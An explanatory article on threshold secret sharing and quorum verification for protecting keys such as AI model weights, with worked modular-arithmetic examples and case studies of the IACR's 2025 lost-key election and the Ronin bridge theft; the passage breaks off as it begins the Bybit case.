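# Threshold secret sharing and multi-source verification for protecting AI data and keys

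## How k-of-n secret sharing and fail-secure checks work

Threshold secret sharing is a cryptographic method for dividing a secret among several parties. The owner turns the secret into n pieces, called shares, and gives one to each of n holders, who may be people, organisations or machines. Any k holders can combine their shares to reconstruct the secret, but k − 1 holders learn nothing about it, even if they pool their shares. In a 3-of-5 scheme, for instance, any three of the five holders can reconstruct the secret. The secret is usually a cryptographic key, a short random number used to decrypt data or sign documents.

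Multi-source verification applies the same idea to claims and requests. A system accepts a claim or grants a request only when a quorum, meaning a set number of separate sources, confirms it, and otherwise rejects it. For example, a bank may require two officers to approve a large payment.

Both methods matter for AI because developers hold data and keys whose theft or loss would be hard to undo. The clearest example is model weights, the numbers a model learned in training, because anyone with them and suitable hardware can run the model. Signing keys and training data raise similar problems. In each case, a designer has to plan for compromise, where an attacker reads a holder's share or controls what the holder does, and for unavailability, where a holder has lost its share, does not respond or refuses to act. Stronger protection against one usually weakens protection against the other.

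### One copy or many

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with the problem of storing an encryption key. Encrypting data leaves a key to protect, and encrypting that key only creates another one. A single copy in a guarded place, such as a computer, a safe or someone's memory, is hard to steal, but one breakdown or sudden death can make the data permanently inaccessible. Keeping copies in several places guards against this loss, but each copy gives a burglar or disloyal employee another chance to steal the key.

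Cutting the key into pieces does little to protect it. Suppose three people each hold four digits of a twelve-digit safe combination. If one of them disappears, the other two are missing four digits, and any two who conspire have 10,000 combinations left to try instead of a trillion.

Ordinary locks can enforce a threshold, but they require an impractical number of locks and keys. Shamir quoted a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when six or more are present. For every group of five, there must be a lock that none of them can open but each of the other six scientists can. So each group of five needs its own lock. Eleven people form 462 different groups of five, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

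### Splitting the number 42

Shamir's scheme uses a curve instead of locks. Two points fix a straight line, and three points fix a parabola. In general, k points fix exactly one polynomial of degree at most k − 1, meaning a formula with no power of x higher than k − 1. The owner sets the height of such a curve at x = 0 to the secret and gives each holder one other point on the curve. Any k holders can combine their points to recover the curve and read off the secret.

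The scheme uses arithmetic modulo a prime, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then return to 0. Adding or subtracting 97 as many times as needed brings any result into this range, so 138 becomes 41 and −55 becomes 42. Addition, subtraction and multiplication otherwise work as usual. Division works too, because 97 is prime. For example, one third is 65, since 3 · 65 = 195, which is 1 more than twice 97. No such number exists modulo 96. The prime must be larger than both the secret and n.

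Suppose the owner wants to split 42 so that any three of five holders can restore it. Three points fix a parabola, so the owner draws two random coefficients between 0 and 96, say 17 and 5, and writes down

q(x) = 42 + 17x + 5x².

The share of holder number i is q(i), modulo 97.

| Holder | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 + 17 + 5 = 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 42 + 34 + 20 = 96 | 96 |
| 3 | 42 + 51 + 45 = 138 | 41 |
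| 4 | 42 + 68 + 80 = 190 | 93 |
| 5 | 42 + 85 + 125 = 252 | 58 |

The owner hands out the shares and erases the polynomial.

To get the secret back, the holders do not need to work out the coefficients. For any given group, the secret is a weighted sum of the group's shares, and the weights depend only on which holders take part. Each weight is the height at x = 0 of a helper curve that equals 1 at one holder's position and 0 at the positions of the others. For holder 1 in the group 1, 2, 3, that curve is (x − 2)(x − 3) divided by (1 − 2)(1 − 3), which at x = 0 comes to 6/2 = 3. The same calculation gives −3 for holder 2 and 1 for holder 3. So the three of them compute

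3 · 64 − 3 · 96 + 41 = −55 = 42 (modulo 97).

Holders 3, 4 and 5 use the weights 10, −15 and 6. They get 410 − 1395 + 348 = −637, and adding 97 seven times gives 42 as well.

### What two shares reveal

An attacker who has broken into holders 1 and 2 knows the shares 64 and 96. In the weighted sum, these contribute 192 − 288 = −96, which is 1 modulo 97, so the secret is the third share plus 1. Each candidate secret s therefore fits the two stolen shares for exactly one value of holder 3's share, s − 1.

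That does not narrow down the secret. If the secret were 10, holder 3 would have 9, and the polynomial would be 10 + 65x + 86x², which passes through 64 and 96. If the secret were 42, holder 3 would have 41. All 97 candidates remain possible, each with one matching third share and one matching polynomial. Because the owner drew both coefficients at random, no polynomial had a better chance than any other. The two shares therefore give the attacker no reason to change any earlier beliefs about the secret.

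Shamir's proof is this argument for general k and p. MIT's lecture notes *Secret Sharing and Reed Solomon Codes* use a counting argument to extend it to thefts of fewer than k − 1 shares. In the example, one stolen share leaves 97², or 9,409, possible polynomials, exactly 97 for each candidate secret. The secrecy does not depend on any problem being hard to compute, so a faster computer would not help the attacker. Cryptographers call this perfect, or information-theoretic, secrecy.

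The proof depends on details of the recipe that might look cosmetic. In ordinary whole-number arithmetic, with coefficients of zero or more, the attacker could work out from the same shares of 64 and 96 that the secret is an even number from 32 to 52, which leaves eleven candidates instead of 97. The random draw also has to include zero. If a programmer requires a non-zero coefficient on x² to guarantee a true parabola, the attacker can rule out 32.

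The proof also leaves out an attacker who learns a little about every share. Measuring a machine's running time or power use can reveal a bit or two of its share, and the same method may work on all n machines. In a simple scheme where all holders must take part and the key is the sum of their bit strings, added column by column without carrying, the last bit of every share gives the last bit of the key. In Shamir's scheme, one well-chosen bit from each share can be enough to recover the whole secret if the arithmetic runs in certain number systems of size 2^m instead of modulo a prime, according to Nguyen (2026), in *Local Leakage Resilience of Shamir Secret Sharing*.

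The guarantees are stronger for primes. Nguyen proved that the scheme withstands any one-bit leak from every share when k is at least a certain fraction of n, slightly below one half. The best earlier result needed k to be about two thirds of n. However, the theorem applies to sufficiently large n, so it does not guarantee security for a committee of five.

### When a holder lies

Secrecy does not protect against a false share. Suppose holder 3 submits 50 instead of 41. The group computes 3 · 64 − 3 · 96 + 50 = −46, which is 51 modulo 97, instead of the correct secret, 42. The group can't tell from the result that a share was false, because 51 is also a possible secret.

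The error is also predictable. A proof in *Composable Security of Distributed Symmetric Key Establishment Protocol* (2023) shows that changing one share moves the result by the size of the change times the holder's weight. Holder 3 has weight 1 and added 9, so the result moved by 9. *How To Share a Secret with Cheaters* (Tompa and Woll, 1988) points out that a liar who knows which holders are taking part can therefore recover the true secret while everyone else gets the wrong one. In this example, the liar subtracts 9 from the announced result of 51. Choosing a prime far larger than any legitimate secret, in the hope that a wrong result will look out of range, does not stop this, because the liar can make the result wrong by exactly one.

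Tompa and Woll fixed this by placing the holders at random, private positions on the curve instead of at 1, 2, 3 and so on. The liar then cannot work out the weights, and a large enough prime makes the chance of an undetected lie as small as the owner likes. But by the time the group notices a lie, the liar has seen the honest shares and knows the secret, while the others know only that somebody lied. To address this, Tompa and Woll proposed hiding the real secret at a random place in a series of dummy values, which the group reconstructs one at a time, so that a liar has to guess the round in which to cheat.

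An authentication tag is a more direct way to catch a false share. When splitting the secret, the owner also draws two random numbers, α and β, gives them to holder 1, and gives holder 3 the tag α · (share) + β. With α = 12 and β = 30, the tag for the share 41 is 12 · 41 + 30 = 522, which is 37 modulo 97. If holder 3 later presents the share 50 with the tag 37, holder 1 computes 12 · 50 + 30 = 630, which is 48 modulo 97, and rejects the share. Holder 3 cannot calculate the right tag for 50, because 97 different pairs of α and β fit the share 41 and the tag 37, and each pair gives a different tag for 50. A guess therefore has one chance in 97 of being right, and real systems use far larger numbers to make that chance much smaller.

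*Unconditionally-Secure Robust Secret Sharing with Compact Shares* (Cevallos, Fehr and colleagues, 2012) describes an older scheme by Rabin and Ben-Or that puts such tags between every pair of holders. A share counts only if it passes the checks of at least k holders. Everyone must present shares and tags before anyone discloses the checking numbers, because a liar could otherwise use those numbers to compute a valid tag.

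Spare shares can do without tags altogether. Suppose all five holders report, and the numbers are 64, 96, 50, 93 and 58. The first three give 51 and the last three give 35. But one parabola, 42 + 17x + 5x², passes through four of the five points, and no other parabola does. In general a group can correct e false shares when

n ≥ k + 2e.

This works because, as Cevallos and colleagues explain, two candidate polynomials that each miss at most e of the n points must agree with each other in at least n − 2e places. If n − 2e is at least k, they agree in k places and are the same polynomial. With n = 5 and k = 3, the group can correct one lie. If one of the honest holders is away, the group can still tell from the remaining four reports that something is wrong, because no parabola fits all of them, but it can't tell who lied. Trying every combination of reports would be slow for large n. McEliece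 and Sarwate observed in *On sharing secrets and Reed-Solomon codes* (1981) that the scheme is closely related to the codes engineers use to repair damaged data, and the decoding methods for those codes find the correct polynomial quickly.

If the scheme must correct the shares of k − 1 liars without tags, the formula gives n ≥ 3k − 2, which is seven holders for k = 3. With tags, n = 2k − 1 is enough, or five holders for k = 3, but the shares are longer and there is a tiny chance of error. Fewer holders won't work, because k − 1 liars would then be at least half of them. According to *From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation* (2021), once attackers may control half of the holders, no scheme that keeps the secret from them can guarantee correction or even identify the liars. All of this assumes that the owner is honest; catching an owner who hands out inconsistent shares takes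 a further technique, verifiable secret sharing.

### How many failures a threshold withstands

Let f be the number of compromised holders and u the number of others who are unavailable. The attacker has f shares, so secrecy requires

k > f.

For recovery, the cautious assumption is that compromised holders also withhold their shares. That leaves n − u − f shares, so recovery requires

n − u − f ≥ k.

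Together, the conditions require n to be at least 2f + u + 1. Tolerating an absent holder takes one extra holder, and tolerating a compromised one takes two, because the attacker gains a share and the group loses it. With u = 0, this is the honest-majority requirement, which Krawczyk (1993) derived in the same way in *Secret Sharing Made Short*.

The condition for recovery depends on what compromised holders do. If they only copy their shares and leave the originals in place, recovery still needs just n − u ≥ k, where u is the number of absent holders. If f holders submit false shares and the shares carry no tags, correcting the errors requires n − u ≥ k + 2f. With tags, the group can detect and discard the false shares, so the condition is n − u − f ≥ k, the same as if those f holders were absent.

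For a fixed number of holders, the choice of k only moves protection from one side to the other.

| Threshold | Compromised holders before the secret leaks: more than | Missing shares before the secret is lost: more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 (five plain copies) | 0 | 4 |
| 2-of-5 | 1 | 3 |
| 3-of-5 | 2 | 2 |
| 4-of-5 | 3 | 1 |
| 5-of-5 | 4 | 0 |

The two figures in each row, k − 1 and n − k, always add up to n − 1, so raising one lowers the other when n is fixed. For this reason, Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev (2019) warn against reading a higher threshold as higher security in *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a report from the US standards agency NIST. In their example, a 3-of-3 signature scheme, an attacker who controls two holders still cannot learn the key, but a single holder who stays silent stops all signing.

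Shamir chose n = 2k − 1, which tolerates as many lost shares as copied ones. In a 3-of-5 scheme, if fire destroys two shares and thieves copy two of the remaining three, the owner can still restore the key but the thieves cannot. If the thieves take those two shares instead of copying them, the owner has only one left and the key is lost.

An even split such as 3-of-5 can reduce the risk of both leaks and loss. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of being compromised in a given period and a separate 5% chance of losing its copy or share. A single copy then has a 5% chance of leaking and a 5% chance of being lost. With five full copies, losing the secret is very unlikely, but the chance of a leak rises to 23%. With a 5-of-5 scheme, a leak is very unlikely, but the chance of loss is 23%. With 3-of-5, both chances are about 0.12%. These figures assume that the holders fail independently. If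 all five run the same flawed software, an attacker who finds the flaw can take every share, and the threshold adds almost no protection.

The number f also grows with time. Shares stolen last year can be combined with shares stolen today, unless the holders have since renewed theirs using a new polynomial with the same secret. f is also a count of shares rather than holders, and one person may hold several. Shamir suggested giving a company's president three shares, each vice-president two and other executives one, so that under a threshold of three the president could sign cheques alone. An attacker who obtained the president's shares would then need no others.

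Holders may be unavailable because they refuse to take part, so any n − k + 1 of them can block action. In a 3-of-5 scheme, any three holders are enough either to act or to block action. Shamir considered this an advantage for groups whose members distrust one another, because requiring unanimity would let any one member block the others.

Both inequalities also apply to multi-source verification, with k as the quorum. If k > f, compromised sources cannot get a false claim accepted on their own. If n − u − f ≥ k, a true claim still passes when the compromised sources deny it and some honest ones are offline.

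### Large data

Perfect secrecy requires every share to be at least as long as the secret. This hardly matters for a 32-byte key, but a terabyte of model weights in a 3-of-5 scheme would become five terabytes of shares, and each reconstruction would have to combine three of the shares.

The usual solution is to encrypt the large file once under a random key and split only the key. Krawczyk illustrated the method with five servers that hold a confidential database, which no two servers may read without a third. Splitting the database itself would put a share as large as the database on every server, taking 400% more storage than a single copy. Splitting only the key adds a few bytes per server, and the encrypted file can be stored anywhere convenient, whole or in fragments.

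Secrecy then depends on the cipher. Because k − 1 shares reveal nothing about the key, an attacker who has them and the encrypted file learns no more than one who has only the encrypted file. An attacker who could learn anything about the data this way could also break the cipher. This guarantee is weaker than perfect secrecy because it holds only against attackers with limited computing power. Krawczyk did not consider that a practical loss, since most real systems already send their shares over encrypted connections.

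The encrypted file needs its own backups, because three key shares are useless if the only copy of the file is lost. Anyone who has rebuilt the key and kept it can open every copy of that file, even after the shares are renewed. To prevent this, the owner would have to encrypt the data again under a new key and destroy all the old copies, including any that a thief has.

### Refusing by default, and who enforces the refusal

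A check can fail to finish because holders do not answer, a network goes down, or a machine crashes, and the designer has to decide in advance what happens then. NIST's *fail secure* glossary entry defines the term as a way of stopping that "prevents loss of secure state when a failure occurs or is detected". Under NIST's *fail safe* entry, protecting life and property comes first, even if the failure opens a security hole. An electric door that stays locked in a power cut is fail-secure, and one that unlocks so people can get out is fail-safe. myctrl.tools' *SC-7(18) Fail Secure*, a copy of a NIST security control, requires that when a firewall breaks down, nothing passes in or out unchecked.

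A threshold check fails secure if it refuses a request when it receives too few answers. This makes the system less available to everyone, including honest users.

A split key has a cryptographic threshold, so nobody has to program a system to refuse access when there are too few shares. Two shares of a 3-of-5 secret rule out none of its possible values, and an administrator has no setting to change that. Any k − 1 holders cannot recover the secret, whoever they are and whatever machines they control. This includes the legitimate owner, who has no emergency override when one share short of the threshold.

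Many systems that advertise a k-of-n rule store the whole key and enforce the rule only in software, without secret sharing. In Shamir's example of company cheques, each executive carries a card with one share. A signing device reads any three cards, rebuilds the signature key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The device holds no secret between cheques, so a burglar who takes it apart finds no key, and a dishonest executive needs two accomplices. A server could instead store the whole key and sign once three executives have clicked a button. But whoever controls that server can change the three to a one, or copy the key and sign somewhere else, so the real threshold is one administrator, or one intruder with an administrator's password.

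A cryptographic threshold differs from the other designs in that k − 1 holders could not act even if every administrator and software supplier helped them.

Shamir's device is vulnerable while it signs, because it then holds the whole key. Inspecting the device beforehand is harmless, as Shamir said, but someone who has tampered with it can make it keep the key instead of destroying it, and the key can then be used without the cards. Secret sharing protects a key in storage, but whoever controls the machine that reconstructs the key can take it. Threshold signatures avoid this problem because k holders sign together without rebuilding the key.

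Approval in software still has advantages. It can apply to a specific request, so that three people approve the export of one file and nothing else. By contrast, a holder who has contributed a share to rebuild a decryption key cannot control what the key is then used to decrypt. Software approval can also expire after an hour, and a manager can replace an approver the same day. If all the approvers lose their passwords, the administrator can restore the company's access, although that administrator could also abuse the server.

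An organisation can combine secret sharing with fail-secure checks by keeping the key in shares and letting software decide which requests reach the holders. An intruder who takes over the software still needs k holders to act, but can show k honest holders a harmless request and use their shares for a different one.

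## An election lost to one missing key share in 2025

In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the non-profit society that runs the main academic conferences in cryptography, could not open the result of its election because one key share was missing. Members were electing three directors and four officers and voting on a change to the bylaws. Voting ran from 17 October to 16 November, according to the election page of the IACR (2025). The society used Helios, an open-source voting system that encrypts each ballot in the voter's browser.

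Three trustees each held a private key, and Helios needed all three to decrypt the result. The trustees were the members of the election committee, whom IACR board minutes (2025) name as Francisco Rodríguez-Henríquez, Moti Yung and Dario Fiore. After the vote closed, two of them uploaded their contributions, but Yung had lost his key. The society called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake", according to Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*.

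On 21 November the IACR voided the election and opened a new one with the same candidates and voter list. It changed the rule to 2-of-3 and promised the trustees clearer written procedures. Yung resigned as trustee, and Michel Abdalla, the society's president at the time, replaced him. The second vote closed on 20 December and produced a result. The IACR's board page lists Allison Bishop, previously vice-president, as president for 2026 to 2028. The lost key delayed the result by about five weeks and meant that members had to vote again. The society could recover by repeating the vote only because the voters still knew what they wanted to vote for.

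### How the trustees open the tally

Helios uses ElGamal encryption, which works with powers of a fixed number modulo a large prime. Powers of 2 modulo 23 are enough to show the method. They repeat every eleven steps because 2¹¹ is 1 modulo 23.

Before the vote, each trustee draws a random exponent as a private key and publishes 2 raised to that power. If the trustees draw 3, 4 and 2, they publish 2³ = 8, 2⁴ = 16 and 2² = 4. Their product, 512, is 6 modulo 23, and 6 becomes the public key that encrypts every ballot. The matching private key is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9, but Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira explain in *REACTIVE* that nobody ever computes it. The three private keys are the shares of that 9, and the threshold is 3-of-3.

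A voter's browser encodes yes as 1 and no as 0, draws a random number r, and sends 2^r and 2^vote × 6^r. Three voters might send the following.

| Voter | Vote | r | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| All three, multiplied | total 2 | total 7 | 13 | 12 |

Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the last row is an encryption of the total, and anyone can compute it without opening a ballot. The 12 in that row is 2^total multiplied by 6⁷. To remove the factor 6⁷, each trustee raises the first number, 13, to the power of his private key. Modulo 23, the results are 13³ = 12, 13⁴ = 18 and 13² = 8. These are the decryption shares, and their product is 3, which equals 6⁷. Dividing 12 by 3 gives 4, or 2², so there were two yes votes. Each trustee also publishes a proof that he used the right key, so a false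 decryption share can be detected.

Now suppose the third trustee has lost his key. The other two can divide 12 by their own decryption shares, which leaves 9. This is 2^total multiplied by the missing share. If the missing share were 9, the total would be 0. If it were 16, 8 or 4, the total would be 1, 2 or 3, respectively. The two trustees can't tell from the ballots which of these is right.

The only trace of the lost key is the public number 4 that its owner published. With numbers this small, anyone can see that 4 is 2² and recover the key. Helios uses numbers hundreds of digits long, and in 2025 nobody had a practical way to work back from the public number to the exponent. Because this secrecy depends on a computation being hard, it is weaker in principle than that of Shamir's scheme, which has no such dependence, but it was enough to stop the IACR from recovering the key.

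Each trustee had made his own key, so no owner or administrator had ever held the full key. That key was the sum of the trustees' keys, so decryption required all of them, whereas a polynomial scheme can issue more shares than are needed to recover the secret. New keys would not have opened ballots already encrypted under the old one, so only a backup of the missing key could have made the count possible.

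### The chances of loss and exposure

The IACR said it had required all three keys so that no two trustees could collude to determine the outcome or the contents of individual votes. The keys protect the secrecy of votes. They do not let trustees rig the result, because anyone can multiply the published ballots and check the proofs, whoever holds the keys. The calculation that decrypts the total works equally well on a single ballot, and Helios publishes the encrypted ballots next to voter identifiers. Trustees with enough keys could therefore read individual votes, or follow the running totals while voting was still open.

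To compare thresholds, suppose that each key has a 2% chance of being lost and a separate 2% chance of being stolen, and that all these events are independent. Under 3-of-3, the count fails unless all three keys survive:

1 − 0.98³ = 0.0588, or 5.9%.

The votes are exposed only if thieves get all three keys:

0.02³ = 0.000008, or 0.0008%.

Under 2-of-3, the count fails if two or three keys are lost. There are three possible pairs, so the chance is

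3 · 0.02² · 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.001184, or 0.12%.

Two stolen keys are also enough to expose the votes, so the chance of exposure is the same 0.12%. With 3-of-5, three of the five keys must be lost or stolen, and both chances are

10 · 0.02³ · 0.98² + 5 · 0.02⁴ · 0.98 + 0.02⁵ = 0.000078, or 0.008%.

The same method gives figures for a single key, a 3-of-4 scheme, and a 3-of-3 scheme in which each trustee keeps a second copy of his key elsewhere.

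| Scheme | Count fails | Votes exposed |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 2% | 2% |
| 3-of-3 | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| 3-of-3, two copies of each key | 0.12% | 0.006% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 3-of-4 | 0.23% | 0.003% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.008% | 0.008% |

On these assumptions, a society that votes once a year under 3-of-3 should expect to lose about one election in 17, almost three times the rate with one key and no backup.

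Real election keys are rarely as independent as in these calculations. Benaloh and colleagues found that election trustees typically all run the same software, usually from a single supplier. If there is a 1% chance that this software leaks every key, the chance of exposure is at least 1% under every scheme in the table.

Keys held by different people are also less independent if they are stored together. In the 2022 general election, officials in Franklin County, Idaho, used ElectionGuard, a voting toolkit from Microsoft with a true k-of-n threshold. The trustees were ordinary citizens, and each had a device that opened only with the trustee's fingerprint. But the election administrator kept the devices in safes, along with copies of the keys on thumb drives, so anyone who could open the safe and read the drives could get the keys without the trustees. Swiss Post holds four keys on four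 machines with four different operating systems, so that one flaw in an operating system does not expose them all. Swiss Post still controls all four machines, although the cantons that run the elections generate further keys of their own.

Collusion fits the model worst of all. Two trustees who conspire are not two independent thefts, because one of them persuades the other.

### The case against 2-of-3

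A reader of Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) asked how the IACR could move to 2-of-3 if the point of three keys was to stop two trustees from colluding. Under the new rule, any two trustees together can read the votes, which the IACR had said it wanted to prevent. On the figures above, the change makes exposure about 150 times as likely, though heise online's *WTF* called it a slight weakening.

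Exposure is also harder to notice. When a key was missing, the public Helios page showed which trustee had not delivered, and everyone knew the count had failed. Two trustees could decrypt ballots on a laptop at home without leaving a trace. The danger also lasts longer, because a stolen key can be used to decrypt the published ballots years later, while a lost key matters only until the count.

But 3-of-3 added very little secrecy and made a failed count much more likely. Moving to 2-of-3 cuts the chance of a failed count by 5.76 percentage points and raises the chance of exposure by 0.12 points. The ratio is 49 to 1, so 3-of-3 is the better choice only if exposing the votes would be more than 49 times as bad as holding the election again. That might well be true of a national election, since a government could punish people for how they voted, but it is harder to believe of an election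 for the officers of a learned society. Exposing the votes under 2-of-3 would also require two trustees to agree to break the rules and trust each other to keep quiet, while under 3-of-3 the count fails if one person mislays one file. A 2-of-3 rule also stops any one trustee from blocking the count.

That is a good defence of 2-of-3 against 3-of-3, but the society had other options. Another reader of Schneier's post proposed 3-of-5, which keeps the old protection against two colluding trustees and survives two lost keys. Even 3-of-4 would have kept that protection and survived one lost key. The simplest fix was to keep a second copy of each key. This makes a failed count about as unlikely as 2-of-3 does, and two colluding trustees still cannot read anything. However, a 3-of-3 count still fails if a trustee is ill, dead or unwilling to use the backup.

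### Other ways to keep an election key

UCLouvain, a Belgian university, had backed up its trustees' keys in an earlier Helios election. The trustees met in person and generated their keys on laptops without hard disks or network connections. They saved the keys on several USB sticks, switched off the laptops and destroyed the boot CDs. The code was short enough for experts to check on the spot.

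Backups need oversight, however, because anyone who holds copies of all the keys can read every vote. Benaloh and colleagues point out that when a volunteer loses a key, people are likely to blame the organiser and the software supplier more than the volunteer. Both therefore have a reason to keep secret copies of all the keys, even if they have no wish to spy on anyone.

Copying keys can also turn a 3-of-3 scheme into a 2-of-3 scheme. If three trustees sit around a table and each gives a copy of his key to the person on his left, everyone holds two of the three keys. Any two people then have the full set, but no one person does. This is useful for Helios, which had no built-in k-of-n option in 2025, according to Security Cryptography Whatever's *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), a podcast episode with a voting systems researcher.

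In systems with a built-in threshold, such as ElectionGuard, each trustee generates a key as before, then splits it among all the trustees with Shamir's scheme. Each trustee adds up the pieces they receive, and the sum is their share of the election's private key, which again nobody computes. This is more complex than the Helios method, which fits in about a dozen lines of code. The trustees must first make sure that they are really writing to one another, then exchange several rounds of secret messages, and even an expert may be unable to review the program during the meeting.

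Complexity can hide mistakes that break secrecy. In the example with 2 and 23, suppose the third trustee waits until the others have published 8 and 16, whose product is 13. He wants the election's public key to be 9, which is 2⁵, so he publishes 9 divided by 13, which is 6. The combined key is now 13 · 6 = 9, and he alone knows its private key, 5, so he can read every ballot without help. Helios prevents this by making each trustee prove that he knows the exponent behind his published number. Benaloh and colleagues found that a threshold protocol published in 2013 with a security proof left this check out. Dishonest trustees could take over the key whenever fewer than k trustees were honest. In a 3-of-4 election, two dishonest trustees could do this, although two shares should reveal nothing. Belenios, a later voting system that cites the protocol, did not have the flaw because its designers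 had added a proof of their own.

At least in its early version, Estonia's internet voting system did not split the decryption key. It kept the whole key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a key without releasing it. The device decrypted the ballots once enough election officials had plugged in their electronic tokens. No official could lose a piece of the key, but the device alone enforced the k-of-n rule. Anyone who extracted the key, or got the device to decrypt ballots that still carried voters' names, could read the votes. If the device broke and there was no backup, the votes could not be counted.

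Benaloh and colleagues propose combining the two approaches. Several secure enclaves (isolated areas inside ordinary processors) would hold the shares in place of people. The enclaves would renew their shares regularly and sign a record of every decryption and of the final deletion of their shares. Outsiders could then check that nobody had opened individual ballots, which no one can check when the trustees are people. The check depends on the hardware being secure, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves by measuring side effects of their computations. An enclave also loses its working memory when the power fails, so the designers would still need a threshold below n in case of an outage between key generation and the count.

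## Two thefts in which the holders were not independent

The election figures were calculated as if each key would be lost or stolen independently of the others. That assumption failed in two thefts of digital currency, from the Ronin bridge in 2022 and from the exchange Bybit in 2025. In each case the thieves tricked one employee and got every approval the rules required.

In both systems, each holder had its own complete signing key, whereas the holders in a threshold signature scheme have shares of one key and sign jointly. A program on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, released the money once it had counted enough valid signatures. Both systems therefore used multi-source verification, with the signers as the sources.

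### Five signatures from one company

Ronin is a blockchain that Sky Mavis ran for its game Axie Infinity. Players moved money to it through a bridge, paying ether, Ethereum's currency, into a program on the Ethereum blockchain and receiving the same amount to spend on Ronin. Withdrawals through the bridge required signatures from five of Ronin's nine validators, the computers that confirm its transactions.

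On 23 March 2022, in two withdrawals, thieves took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a token pegged to the dollar. The FBI put the loss at $620 million and blamed the North Korean hacking groups Lazarus Group and APT38, as UPI (2022) reported.

Sky Mavis controlled four of the nine validators. According to the company's postmortem, Ronin's *Back to Building*, attackers compromised one employee, got into the company's network and reached all four. They needed one more signature, which they got from a validator belonging to the Axie DAO, a separate organisation connected with the game. In November 2021, when the game had more users than it could handle, Sky Mavis had asked the DAO to help it hand out free transactions, and the DAO had allowed the company to sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, so whoever controlled Sky Mavis's systems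 could also get the DAO's signature.

Sky Mavis had no system for tracking large outflows. It discovered the theft six days later, when a user tried to withdraw 5,000 ether and could not.

Sky Mavis had chosen the low threshold because some validators fell behind the others or got stuck while synchronising, according to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), and a higher threshold would have left withdrawals waiting for them. After the theft, the company named the small number of validators as the root cause. That is only partly right, because nine validators run by nine different organisations would have been much harder to rob.

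### Counting break-ins

Security against theft depends on how many separate break-ins it takes to get k approvals, which was one for Ronin. Availability depends on how many separate outages would leave fewer than k holders able to sign. The table gives both counts, assuming that Sky Mavis's four validators fail together and that the other five have separate operators.

| Arrangement | Break-ins needed to steal | Outages needed to stop withdrawals |
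|---|---|---|
| 5-of-9, as in March 2022 | 1 | 2 |
| 5-of-9, old permission withdrawn | 2 | 2 |
| 8-of-9, old permission withdrawn | 5 | 1 |
| 5-of-9, nine separate operators | 5 | 5 |
| 8-of-9, nine separate operators | 8 | 2 |

Sky Mavis raised the threshold to eight as soon as it discovered the theft. With the old permission gone, a thief would then have needed Sky Mavis and four other operators. But an outage at Sky Mavis alone would have stopped every withdrawal. Nine separate operators under the old 5-of-9 rule would have given the same protection against theft and kept working through outages at any four of them.

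The higher threshold also makes withdrawals stall more often if validators often fall behind. Suppose each validator is out of step 5% of the time, independently of the others. Withdrawals then stall 0.003% of the time under 5-of-9 and 7.1% of the time under 8-of-9, because under 8-of-9 two out-of-step validators are enough to stop them.

Sky Mavis also replaced its old validators and closed the bridge for three months, until 28 June. It had 11 validators by the time of the postmortem and planned to have 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. ITPro's *Cyber attackers' NFT blockchain heist nets hundreds of millions in stolen cryptocurrency* points out that more signers make signing slower. Adding signers improves security only if it also adds operators. If 11 of 21 validators had to sign, and one company ran ten and could sign for another, a thief would again need only a single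 break-in.

The company promised to require a person's approval for very large withdrawals. This rule makes honest customers wait, but under it someone would have had to approve both fraudulent withdrawals on 23 March. It protects the funds only if the thief cannot also send the approval from the network already under attack.

### A 1% chance of a shared flaw

Separate operators can still share a weakness. Every Ronin validator, for example, had to install the same software update before the bridge reopened, and a flaw in such an update could expose them all.

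The independent-failure calculation for the election keys needs only one extra term to cover this. Let P be the chance that thieves collect k approvals through separate thefts, and let c be the chance that one shared flaw exposes every holder. The total chance of exposure is

c + (1 − c) · P.

The figures below are for five holders, each with a 2% chance of theft and a separate 2% chance of loss, with c = 1%.

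| Threshold | Exposure, separate thefts only | Exposure with shared flaw | Secret lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 9.6% | 10.5% | 0.0000003% |
| 2-of-5 | 0.38% | 1.38% | 0.00008% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.008% | 1.008% | 0.008% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.00008% | 1.00008% | 0.38% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.0000003% | 1.0000003% | 9.6% |

Going from 3-of-5 to 5-of-5 lowers the total chance of exposure only from 1.008% to 1.000%, even though it makes separate thefts about 24,000 times less likely to succeed. It also raises the chance of losing the secret from 0.008% to 9.6%. Halving the chance of a shared flaw reduces exposure much more, to about 0.51% under 3-of-5.

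Another option is to make sure that no single flaw affects k holders. Suppose the five holders run three different programs, split two, two and one, and each program has its own 1% chance of a fatal flaw. Three programs might now fail instead of one, but under 3-of-5 a thief needs two flaws, or one flaw and at least one separate theft, or three separate thefts. The chance of exposure falls to about 0.15%. Two programs would not be enough, because at least three holders would have to run the same one. The drawback is that somebody has to write, test and update three programs that must still work together.

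The 1% is only an illustration, and nobody can measure such a figure accurately before the flaw is discovered. But any c much larger than P leads to the same conclusion, and P shrinks very quickly as k rises.

### Three signers and one screen

Bybit kept a large amount of ether in a cold wallet, one whose signing keys normally stay offline. Moving the ether required three signatures. The signers prepared and approved transactions on the website of Safe, which supplies wallets that need several signatures.

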